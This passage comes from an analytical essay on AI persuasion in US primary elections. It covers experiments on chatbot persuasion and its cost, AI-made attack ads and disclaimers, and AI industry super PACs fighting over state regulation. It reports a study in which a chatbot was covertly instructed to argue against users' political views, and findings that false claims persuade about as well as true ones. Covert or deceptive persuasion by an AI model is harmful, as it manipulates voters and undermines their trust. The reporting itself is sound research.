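Campaigns change very few votes in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 40 field experiments, most of which compared voters contacted by a real campaign with similar voters it had left alone, and then ran nine more. Their best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence.

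They think party labels are a large part of the reason. By November, most voters have already heard plenty about the candidates, and a Republican who learns something unflattering about the Republican nominee will usually vote for that nominee anyway. Primary voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, so a campaign has more room to persuade them.

Kalla and Broockman did find larger effects in primaries, but the evidence is thin. Seven estimates from earlier primaries average about 4.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero. The estimates range from 0.4 points for automated phone calls to 42 points for a candidate knocking on doors. In one of their own experiments, during the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, an organisation canvassed voters six weeks before the election, and a week later support for its candidate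 was up by about 11 points. In the last week of the campaign the estimate was still 9 points, though no longer statistically significant. But no incumbent was running, and voters are probably harder to win away from an incumbent they already know.

A later study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, published in 2020, reported 59 experiments with advertisements from the 2016 presidential race. The effects were small in both the primary season and the general election, which casts some doubt on whether primaries are different. But almost everyone already had an opinion of those candidates, and an unknown challenger for a House seat may have more to gain from a first advertisement.

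If advertising can persuade primary voters because they can't choose between candidates by party, it may persuade fewer of them when a popular president endorses someone. Republican voters who know which candidate Trump supports have a cue almost as simple as a party label, so extra advertising may change few of their minds. AI campaigning could therefore add less to a president's threat than to one from a donor or faction whose support means little to most voters.

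### What an AI can do in a conversation

The newest experiments test persuasion through conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 6,923 people to chat by text with either an AI system or a human, without telling them which. In most of the experiments, participants discussed a British policy proposal and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

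The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics and had three weeks' notice and paid research time. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters they had coached. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. That could suit an attack on an incumbent, because an AI can make many claims, fair or unfair, about the thousands of votes in the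 incumbent's record.

The same team tested fundraising, which matters because a challenger needs money to be viable. After talking to an AI or a canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Still, giving away part of a bonus just received from a researcher is much easier than sending $50 to an unfamiliar candidate for Congress.

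These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months. Kalla and Broockman found that early contact in general elections moved voters at first but had no detectable effect by election day. A challenger would do best to hold these conversations in the last few weeks before the primary, when the incumbent is also campaigning hardest.

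### From policies to candidates

Chatbots seem to move opinions about famous candidates less than opinions about policies. In 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in which a chatbot argued for a candidate in a real election. A roughly six-minute conversation moved support for Trump or Harris by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The website Brewminate reports a shift of almost four points among Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, and more than two among Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. A smaller American test on legalising psychedelic drugs produced shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points.

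The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of the experiments cited here tested AI persuasion on a choice between candidates of the same party, which is the choice primary voters face. Party labels can't keep these voters from switching candidates, so the effect might be closer to the ten points in Canada than to the two to four in the United States. However, primary voters tend to know more about politics than other voters, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

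A challenger also needs supporters to turn out. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by a team that overlaps with Hackenburg's, reports sizable effects on opinions and on political behaviour, including signing petitions and donating money. Voting in a primary takes more effort than signing a petition, however. Fact-heavy conversations, which do most to change opinions, were also less effective at getting people to act, so a campaign may need one kind of conversation to win people over and another to get them to vote.

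### Getting voters to talk

The people in these experiments had agreed to talk and were paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues' policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is a lot to ask of a voter who is busy with something else.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it, mostly for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

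The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by a statistically insignificant 1 point, although a more sensitive three-question measure showed a small effect.

One reason is that 40 percent of the group never encountered the message about basic income. The chatbot brought it up in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, even though the researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics. But the people who did encounter it hardly changed their minds either. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention during a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

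A sponsor who buys AI tools couldn't use the covert method, because only the company that runs a popular chatbot can change its instructions. A campaign has to start an open conversation, and few voters seek one out. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. The share might be higher before a primary, when voters know less about the candidates, but it would have to be many times higher to matter.

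Text messages may be a better way to reach voters, because a challenger could text the party's registered voters directly instead of waiting for them to find a chatbot. Campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns now use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. None of these experiments measured how many voters would reply and keep replying long enough to change their minds, which is the number that matters most here.

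Voters also think less of campaigns that use AI to contact them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Some read that a human would contact them, and others that an AI chatbot would. Americans were as willing to take part with a chatbot as with a human, but they rated the AI version 0.58 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale and the organisation behind it 0.55 points worse. Since nobody talked to a chatbot, these ratings may reflect people's opinion of AI more than how they would react to a good conversation.

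### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by advertising. They started from an experiment in which an AI conversation and a video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points immediately, with about 5 points remaining a month later.

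Showing someone a YouTube advertisement near an election costs about 5 cents. Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would have only 1 percent of the effect the video had in the experiment, because people pay less attention at home. It would then persuade 0.05 percent of viewers, at a cost of $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per person persuaded. A chatbot conversation cost them between $2.39 and $3.68, nearly all of it to recruit the person. They assumed that the conversation would keep its full 5-point effect, which gives a cost of $48 to $74 per person persuaded.

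The result depends almost entirely on treating the two methods so differently. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of its effect an advertisement would keep in the real world, then used the lowest answer, 1 percent. The median was 14 percent, which the last column of the table applies to both methods.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter, as estimated | Cost if both keep 14% of their effect |
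|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, through a Facebook or Instagram ad | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, through an ad offering $1 to talk | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The last column probably understates the value of chatbots, because someone who chooses to talk to one is likely to be paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start. But at these prices, a conversation has to be about 50 to 75 times as persuasive as an advertisement to be worth the money.

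Better models narrow that gap only a little. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the immigration test with newer models and found an average effect of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The newer models were therefore about 1.5 times as persuasive as the videos on immigration and 2.3 times as persuasive on the minimum wage. If advertising works better in primaries than in general elections, the assumption that it loses 99 percent of its effect is least plausible in primaries.

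Chatbots are also limited by how few people will talk to them. The advertisement that offered $1 for a conversation reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them typed at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to all 60,000 voters in the earlier example of a House primary would produce about 530 conversations. If those conversations had a 5-point effect, the campaign would gain roughly 27 votes for about $2,000. That could have reversed Spencer Deery's three-vote win in Indiana, but not Thomas Massie's defeat in Kentucky.

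### Do AI-made ads work, and do voters punish them?

Most primary voters are more likely to see an AI-made video than to argue with a campaign's chatbot. Because the video costs less to make than an ordinary one, it only has to persuade about as well to be useful to a sponsor. Massie thought the videos against him had worked on older voters. A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, swayed opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. That would make AI ads a cheaper substitute for conventional ones, but an incumbent would have no more to fear from each showing.

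Telling people that AI wrote an argument doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, using written messages about policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer, and that most people believed the label.

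Disclaimers on video ads do seem to make voters more distrustful. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, using the same script but generating the candidate's voice and facial expressions with AI in one of them. Separate groups saw each version with and without a disclaimer, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. FiftyPlusOne reported that the disclaimer increased distrust significantly. Because the researchers put it on the ordinary ad too, much of the distrust may come from the warning itself. Consultants who make such ads have an interest in that conclusion.

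But an earlier university experiment had similar results. Scott Brennen's team at New York University showed people ads for made-up candidates, as he describes in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). An AI disclaimer left opinions of the candidates unchanged or made them worse. With attack ads, viewers were more likely to think badly of the sponsor than of the candidate under attack, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. A challenger whose ad against an incumbent had that effect would be better off not running it.

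Both sets of results can be right. People can judge an argument about student athletes without caring who wrote it, but with an attack ad they also have to decide whether to trust whoever made it. One of the labels in Brennen's experiment, based on Michigan's law, warned that the video showed "speech or conduct that did not occur", which sounds like an accusation of lying. A label that only mentioned AI might do less damage.

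Voters already dislike AI campaigning in general. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports this finding from three studies of more than 7,600 Americans, and political scientist Sarah Kreps told Axios that distrust of AI is the one thing left and right seem to agree on. However, voters may dislike a tactic and still vote for the candidate who benefits from it. The hotel video of Massie carried an AI notice, and Ed Gallrein still won comfortably, although he might have won by more without it.

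Any penalty also depends on voters noticing the AI and knowing whom to blame. Most of the AI-made ads in the Wesleyan group's October count carried no disclaimer. When a super PAC pays for the attacks, voters who resent them can't vote against the super PAC. If those voters don't blame the challenger either, the outside groups that make many primary threats have the least to fear from a backlash.

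## Who gains most from cheaper campaigning: party leaders, insurgents or incumbents?

A super PAC can make AI ads for a president, a rebellious faction or an incumbent, so cheaper campaigning strengthens party loyalty only if the people who want loyalty gain more from it than their rivals do. If insurgents gain most, legislators may come to fear activists more than their own leaders. If incumbents gain most, they can more safely defy anyone, including party leaders.

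### Three views of who gains

Some people expect AI to help outsiders who lack money. Mark Meckler told Davis Vanguard that someone who uses AI well can make an ad as good as one from a candidate with $50 million in the bank. He predicted "a wave of candidates without big funding winning primaries". He also expects AI to take over placing ads, for which he says consultants generally charge 15 percent. That fee would be $180,000 on the $1.2 million of airtime in the earlier example of a House challenge, more than the challenger saved by making the ads with AI.

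Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* also predicts that AI will make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats, partly because it gets them noticed. In 2024, two long-shot opponents of Don Beyer, a House Democrat from Virginia, debated an AI avatar of him after he declined to take part. That kind of attention probably won't last, because voters have now seen years of AI-generated political videos.

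Others expect AI to help whoever is already strong. A program that writes fundraising emails is more useful to a campaign with a long list of past donors. Software that produces hundreds of versions of an ad, like that of the Republican firm Push Digital Group, is more useful to a client who can pay to show them. A first-time challenger also has much less data for AI to analyse than a national party committee. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, uses AI to analyse data and find new small donors as well as to make ads, according to Axios.

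Finally, the gains may cancel out if everyone has the same tools, since an incumbent could answer a cheap attack with an equally cheap reply. By June 2026, candidates and strategists in both parties were rushing to adopt AI, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Campaigns Go All-In on AI* (2026).

These views rest on different assumptions about how AI changes a campaign budget. Suppose a challenger has $100,000, an incumbent has $1 million, and each has to spend $25,000 making an ad before showing it to anyone. All the numbers in this table are invented.

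| What AI does | Challenger's advertising | Incumbent's advertising | Incumbent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $75,000 | $975,000 | 13 to 1 |
| Cuts the cost of making the ad to $500 | $99,500 | $999,500 | 10 to 1 |
| Makes each dollar of advertising twice as effective | Worth $150,000 | Worth $1.95 million | 13 to 1 |
| Makes advertising 20% more effective for the challenger and 50% for the incumbent, who has better data | Worth $90,000 | Worth $1.46 million | 16 to 1 |

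Cheaper production reduces the incumbent's advertising advantage from 13-to-1 to 10-to-1, but the incumbent still has $900,000 more advertising than the challenger. The challenger's extra $24,500 matters most if voters have never heard of the challenger and have already seen plenty of the incumbent.

### What Twitter did for new politicians

Political scientists have had a similar debate about the internet since the early 2000s. Some thought it would let poorly funded candidates compete on more equal terms, while others expected the candidates who dominated offline to dominate online too. Small online donations are concentrated among a few famous candidates, which supports the second view.

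*Social Media and Political Contributions* (Petrova, Sen and Yildirim, 2020) provides some of the best evidence for the first. It covers 1,834 politicians running for Congress who opened personal Twitter accounts between 2009 and 2014, and compares the donations under $1,000 that each received before and after joining.

Candidates might join Twitter just as their campaigns get busier, and the busier campaign could itself raise donations. Petrova and colleagues therefore compared candidates in states with higher and lower Twitter use. A busier campaign should raise donations in both, but a Twitter account should help more where more people will see it. They also found no matching jump in news coverage, television advertising or campaign spending around the time candidates joined.

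In the month a candidate joined Twitter, weekly donations to candidates who had never been elected to Congress rose by an extra 4.7 percent in the high-use states in 2009 and an extra 41.4 percent in 2014. The growth between the two years mostly reflects Twitter's growing popularity. Candidates who had already won a seat in Congress saw no detectable gain.

Twitter seems to have helped candidates by making more people aware of them. The extra money came from people who had not given to the candidate before, and the effect was larger for House candidates than for Senate candidates, who are usually better known. Candidates who posted more anti-establishment messages also tended to gain more. A cheap way to become known probably helps insurgents with no powerful sponsor the most, because a challenger whom the president endorses will get publicity anyway.

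The sums were small, though. For 2014, Petrova and colleagues estimated the extra money at $2,565 if the effect lasted eight weeks and $7,728 if it lasted until the election. That was between 1 and 3.1 percent of what the average new House candidate raised. Even the higher figure is about 15 percent of the $50,000 threshold Fowler and Fu use for a viable challenger.

These estimates cover all candidates new to Congress, including those running for open seats and those who faced an incumbent only in November. They also leave out any gain that candidates made equally in both kinds of state, so the full benefit of joining Twitter may have been larger. But for a primary challenger who needs $2 million, an extra $8,000 is only 0.4% of the total.

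### Who started advertising on Facebook

Facebook let candidates buy small amounts of advertising and show it only to people near their district, while a television ad usually reaches a whole media market. As a result, many candidates who had never been able to advertise on television advertised on Facebook. Of the 7,298 candidates for Congress, statewide office and state legislatures who advertised on either medium in 2018, 6,024 used only Facebook, 242 used only television and 1,032 used both.

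The difference was greatest in small races. Fewer than 10 percent of state legislative candidates advertised on television, while close to 40 percent advertised on Facebook, and challengers in these races were more likely than incumbents to use Facebook. This is good evidence that cheaper advertising lets more outsiders reach voters. But candidates overall still spent about ten times as much on television as on Facebook. *Election Advertising on Meta, Google, and Snapchat in 2024* found that most of federal candidates' media spending still went to radio and television six years later.

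Comparing the 2018 ads that the same candidate ran on Facebook and television removes differences between rich and poor candidates. A candidate's Facebook ads attacked the opponent less often than their television ads did, were about 10 percentage points less likely to mention a policy issue, and were more openly partisan. Candidates seem to have used Facebook, the cheaper medium, mainly to rouse existing supporters, whereas a primary challenger has to persuade the incumbent's supporters to switch.

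This comparison includes only candidates' own ads, so it leaves out ads from the super PACs that carry out many primary threats. The Facebook records also begin in late May 2018, after some states had held their primaries. Facebook made it cheaper to show an ad, while AI mostly makes it cheaper to produce one. A state House candidate can now combine the two savings. The Texas Tribune reported that in 2026 Kat Wall, a Republican primary challenger to Texas state representative Angelia Orr, posted a satirical AI video on YouTube that mocked Orr's voting record with fake versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping.

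### Republicans run most of the AI ads

Republicans have been much more willing than Democrats to show voters AI-made ads. The Wesleyan Media Project found a large gap in May 2026, and it had grown by the autumn, based on the October share of spending in EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) and a November figure from Deck.

| Count in 2026 | Republican share of AI-made ads | Democratic share of AI-made ads | Republican share of spending on them |
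|---|---|---|---|
| May | 70% | 18% | Not given |
| September | 80% | 11% | 83% |
| October | 81% | 12% | 88% |
| November | 90% | Not given | Not given |

Republicans' higher overall ad spending explains only part of the gap. They accounted for about 58 percent of ad spending in Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October, according to figures in Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

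The gap is much smaller among political consultants. In a survey reported by Axios, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones said they used AI daily. Many Democrats may be using it for work that voters don't see. Some worry about privacy and jobs, and the Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allows Google's Gemini. For Republicans, the White House has set an example by posting AI-generated videos that praise Trump and mock his critics.

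Democrats may even have an advantage in building campaign technology. Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund, says it has invested $50 million since 2017, with a significant focus on AI. According to Schneier on Security, its Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, has announced only one investment since 2022, of $50,000. If Democrats become less reluctant to show voters AI-made ads, they could probably catch up quickly.

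This evidence doesn't show whether AI has strengthened Republican leaders. The counts group ads by party, so they combine a super PAC's attack on a Republican rebel, the rebel's reply and a Republican's attack on a Democrat. Most of the spending also came after the primaries.

### John Cornyn had the money and the AI

If AI helps candidates who are already strong, Senator John Cornyn of Texas should have been well placed to benefit. In the first round of the Republican primary in March 2026, his side spent $69 million, roughly 17 times as much as Ken Paxton's, according to KRGV's *Cornyn and Paxton bury each other in negative ads* (2026). In mid-May, during the runoff, it was still outspending Paxton's side by more than four to one. Advertising spending had passed $109 million by the day before the vote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cornyn and Paxton flood Texas airwaves in final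 day* (2026).

Cornyn used AI against both main rivals. One video showed Representative Wesley Hunt, who finished a distant third, as a show dog. Another, a music video set to the tune of "Love Shack" by the B-52s, accused an animated Paxton of corruption and infidelity. *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* (Caldwell, 2026) reported that the band demanded that the campaign stop using the song. Paxton had already released an AI-made video of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman.

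Since both candidates used AI and both were already well known, any advantage from it may have cancelled out. Few voters were also left to persuade by the runoff. In one survey, 7 percent were undecided and more than 90 percent planned to stick with their first-round choice. A University of Houston poll had Paxton three points ahead before Trump endorsed him, so the endorsement may have widened an existing lead.

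Paxton won with far less money than Cornyn, but he was hardly the kind of outsider Meckler had in mind. He had been the state's attorney general for more than a decade, and voters knew about him without AI ads. The race also split the Republican leadership. Senate Republican leaders helped pay for Cornyn's defence in the first round, and the president later backed Paxton. Cheaper campaigning can't strengthen party leaders as a group if they support different candidates.

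Early in the runoff, Lone Star Liberty, a super PAC supporting Paxton, spent just under $10,000 to show an ad in West Palm Beach, Florida, near Trump's home at Mar-a-Lago, apparently to reach Trump himself. The ad said that Cornyn had betrayed Trump, according to KRGV. Trump later endorsed Paxton, though there is no way to know whether the ad influenced him.

Producing an ad conventionally would have cost $25,000, more than twice as much as showing it there. With AI, almost any challenger could afford to make a video accusing an incumbent of disloyalty and try to get it in front of the president. Incumbents who expect this have another reason to avoid votes that would look bad in such a video. In a party with one dominant leader, cheap ads could therefore increase loyalty even if they never persuade a voter.

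### Did AI help to beat Democratic incumbents?

The 2026 Democratic primaries seem at first to have favoured the kind of insurgent that AI might help. On 23 June, candidates backed by Zohran Mamdani, New York City's democratic socialist mayor, beat two sitting House members (Fortune, 2026). Darializa Avila Chevalier, a 32-year-old community organiser, beat Adriano Espaillat, the 71-year-old chair of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus. Brad Lander, a former city comptroller, beat Dan Goldman.

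Espaillat lost even though House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had endorsed him, according to Michigan Public. With 86 percent of the votes counted, Avila Chevalier led 49.3 percent to 46 percent, according to JTA's *From Columbia protests to Democratic nominee, Avila Chevalier completes Mamdani’s sweep* (2026).

A week later in Colorado, Melat Kiros, another democratic socialist, beat Diana DeGette, who first took the seat the year Kiros was born. In August a progressive state representative, Donavan McKinney, beat Shri Thanedar in Michigan. The other three defeated House Democrats were John Larson of Connecticut, and Al Green and Julie Johnson of Texas.

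There is no good evidence that AI tools decided any of these races. NPR doesn't mention AI in its review of the year's primary defeats. West Side Spirit's *Behind Avila Chevalier’s Stunning Victory over Espaillat in C.D. 13* (2026) credits Mamdani with propelling Avila Chevalier's campaign. In April, Axios reported that Democrats, with few exceptions, weren't using AI in ads.

Some of the winning campaigns probably used a chatbot to draft emails or do research, since most political consultants now use AI every week. But their opponents could do the same, and nobody has shown that the challengers benefited more. The defeats are good evidence that insurgents can beat incumbents whom party leaders support. We can't learn much about AI from them, except that insurgents could win without visibly relying on it.

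### One dominant leader or several factions

Among Republicans, cheap campaigning could help Trump most by letting him influence races too small to be worth a conventional campaign. Endorsing a challenger costs him almost nothing, but telling voters about the endorsement is expensive, and AI saves the largest share of the budget in small races.

For example, suppose Trump's allies have $5 million to spend against state legislators. If they spend $50,000 per race, half on making an ad and half on airtime, they can target 100 legislators. If AI cuts the cost of making each ad to $500, each race costs $25,500 with the same airtime, and they can target 196. Each threat is no stronger, but nearly twice as many legislators have a reason to worry.

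Reusing one ad with different names could save money even without AI. The allies would also need 196 plausible challengers, so cheaper campaigning would have the largest effect if they already had candidates ready and lacked only the money to promote them.

Trump's influence is personal, so a future Republican leader may not inherit it. If several Republicans compete to succeed him, each could use cheap ads to threaten members who support a rival. Republican legislators would then face conflicting demands, as Democrats already do.

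No single endorsement has that much power among Democrats. Suppose Jeffries asks a New York City Democrat to support an immigration compromise, and Mamdani threatens to back a challenger against anyone who votes for it. After Espaillat's defeat, the member can't count on Jeffries' endorsement for protection, so the safer choice may be to vote against the leadership. Threats from opposite directions can therefore weaken a leader's control even when members fear each one. Cheaper campaigning would let more factions make such threats.

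Cheaper primary challenges wouldn't all push Democratic members to the left, because a business group or a pro-Israel donor could also use cheap ads against a progressive incumbent. Members would then face different demands in different districts, which would make it harder for party leaders to keep them united. Activists on the left may also adopt AI more slowly than their opponents, because many Democrats distrust it.

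These conflicts matter most when Democrats are in the majority, because majority-party members were the ones who became less loyal after surviving a challenge from their party's extreme. If cheap campaigning produces more of these challenges, a Democratic majority could become harder to lead, while a Republican majority could become easier for a president like Trump to control.

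## Can primary threats weaken legislatures' oversight of AI?

Votes on AI are a good place to look for the effects of primary threats, because the president and a rich industry both want particular results. By early July 2026, the two largest networks of AI industry super PACs had raised more than $200 million, according to CNBC. That money can frighten legislators whether or not the ads it pays for are made with AI.

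### What legislators decide

The hardest fights are about preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't. A moratorium goes further and stops states from regulating even if Congress has passed no rules to replace theirs. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, told CNBC there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing".

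Legislatures also vote on safety rules for the companies that train the largest models. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill from early 2026, is a typical example. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These large developers would have had to publish a safety plan, add a child protection plan for popular chatbots, and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue. California and New York passed safety laws for large developers in 2025, and Illinois passed one in 2026 that also requires yearly outside audits.

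Legislatures can also supervise the government's own use of AI, such as in policing or immigration enforcement. A 2025 Texas law requires state agencies to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system on a government website, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). A president's primary threat could do the most damage to this kind of oversight, because it would discourage members of Congress from checking the president's own administration. But no primary threat over the government's own use of AI is well documented, so almost all the evidence concerns rules for private companies.

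### Republicans who broke with the White House

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. Governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, then tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill but conceded defeat in December, as Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported. That month Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws and directing the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

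In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption of state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from setting their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would keep state rules that protect minors. In November Trahan published an outline that would also keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules, so much of the federal standard would become a minimum that states could exceed.

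Nearly every Republican senator therefore voted against a moratorium that Trump's AI advisers wanted. They were safe voting together, since a president can't back challengers against almost the whole party. Leaders dropped the provision from the defence bill before members had to vote on it. Trump publicly threatened state senators with primary challenges over Indiana's map, but he doesn't seem to have done the same to anyone in Congress over preemption. Republicans will clearly defy the White House on AI when nobody singles them out, but these cases are weak evidence of what they would do if they were singled out.

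In September 2026, after Trump had dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax", more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). But talking to a reporter is less of a commitment than casting a vote. Nearly every state had also held its primary by then, so members on the ballot that year no longer had to worry about one.

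### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, supports light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. OpenAI itself doesn't give to political committees, according to Deseret News (2026).

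Public First launched a few months later to counter it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts at preemption. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million on the condition that it be spent on educating the public about AI policy, not on elections. That condition matters less if the gift frees up other donations for campaigning, and the nonprofit doesn't disclose its donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the super PAC network $1 million.

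Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. The two networks disagree less than their fights suggest. Both support some AI rules, particularly to protect children. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who heads Public First's nonprofit, told CNBC he could accept preemption of state laws as part of a comprehensive federal law.

Both networks also have donors with money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, which strict rules could slow down. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that critics in the industry accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would handicap its competitors. Anthropic says its proposals apply only to companies earning more than $500 million a year.

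### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target in 2026 was Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for large AI developers. Bores was a data scientist at the software company Palantir until he quit over its work on immigration enforcement. He ran for the House in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring.

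No incumbent was running, so the race couldn't punish a sitting member of Congress. It could still be a warning to state legislators who hope for higher office, because an industry group could keep them from winning it even if their current seat is safe. Bores said this was the aim, telling Riccardi (2026), in *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*, that if he lost, "that intimidation they're trying on Congress will be successful".

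Before signing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul pressed legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supports the resulting law but, according to CNBC, opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version.

The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, according to Sledge's analysis of federal election filings. Leading the Future spent slightly more than $8 million of that against Bores, which leaves about $13 million from Public First in his favour. Stan puts Public First's spending higher, at about $15 million, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules. A week before the vote, the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, had pledged $3.5 million for Bores, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi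 (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

Micah Lasher, another Democratic state legislator, won the primary on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

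Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of AI safety rules out of Congress, but it may have made an example of someone, since the law's author lost and a co-sponsor whom the network did not oppose won. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the message to politicians was that they would become targets if they led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Such a threat might make it harder to find someone willing to write a bill even if it changed no one's vote, and studies of roll-call votes would miss that effect.

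The attacks probably did not decide the race. Lasher was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to support him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that the attacks had backfired. Calvin said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But Public First's money probably helped Bores too, and Calvin has an interest in portraying the attacks as a failure.

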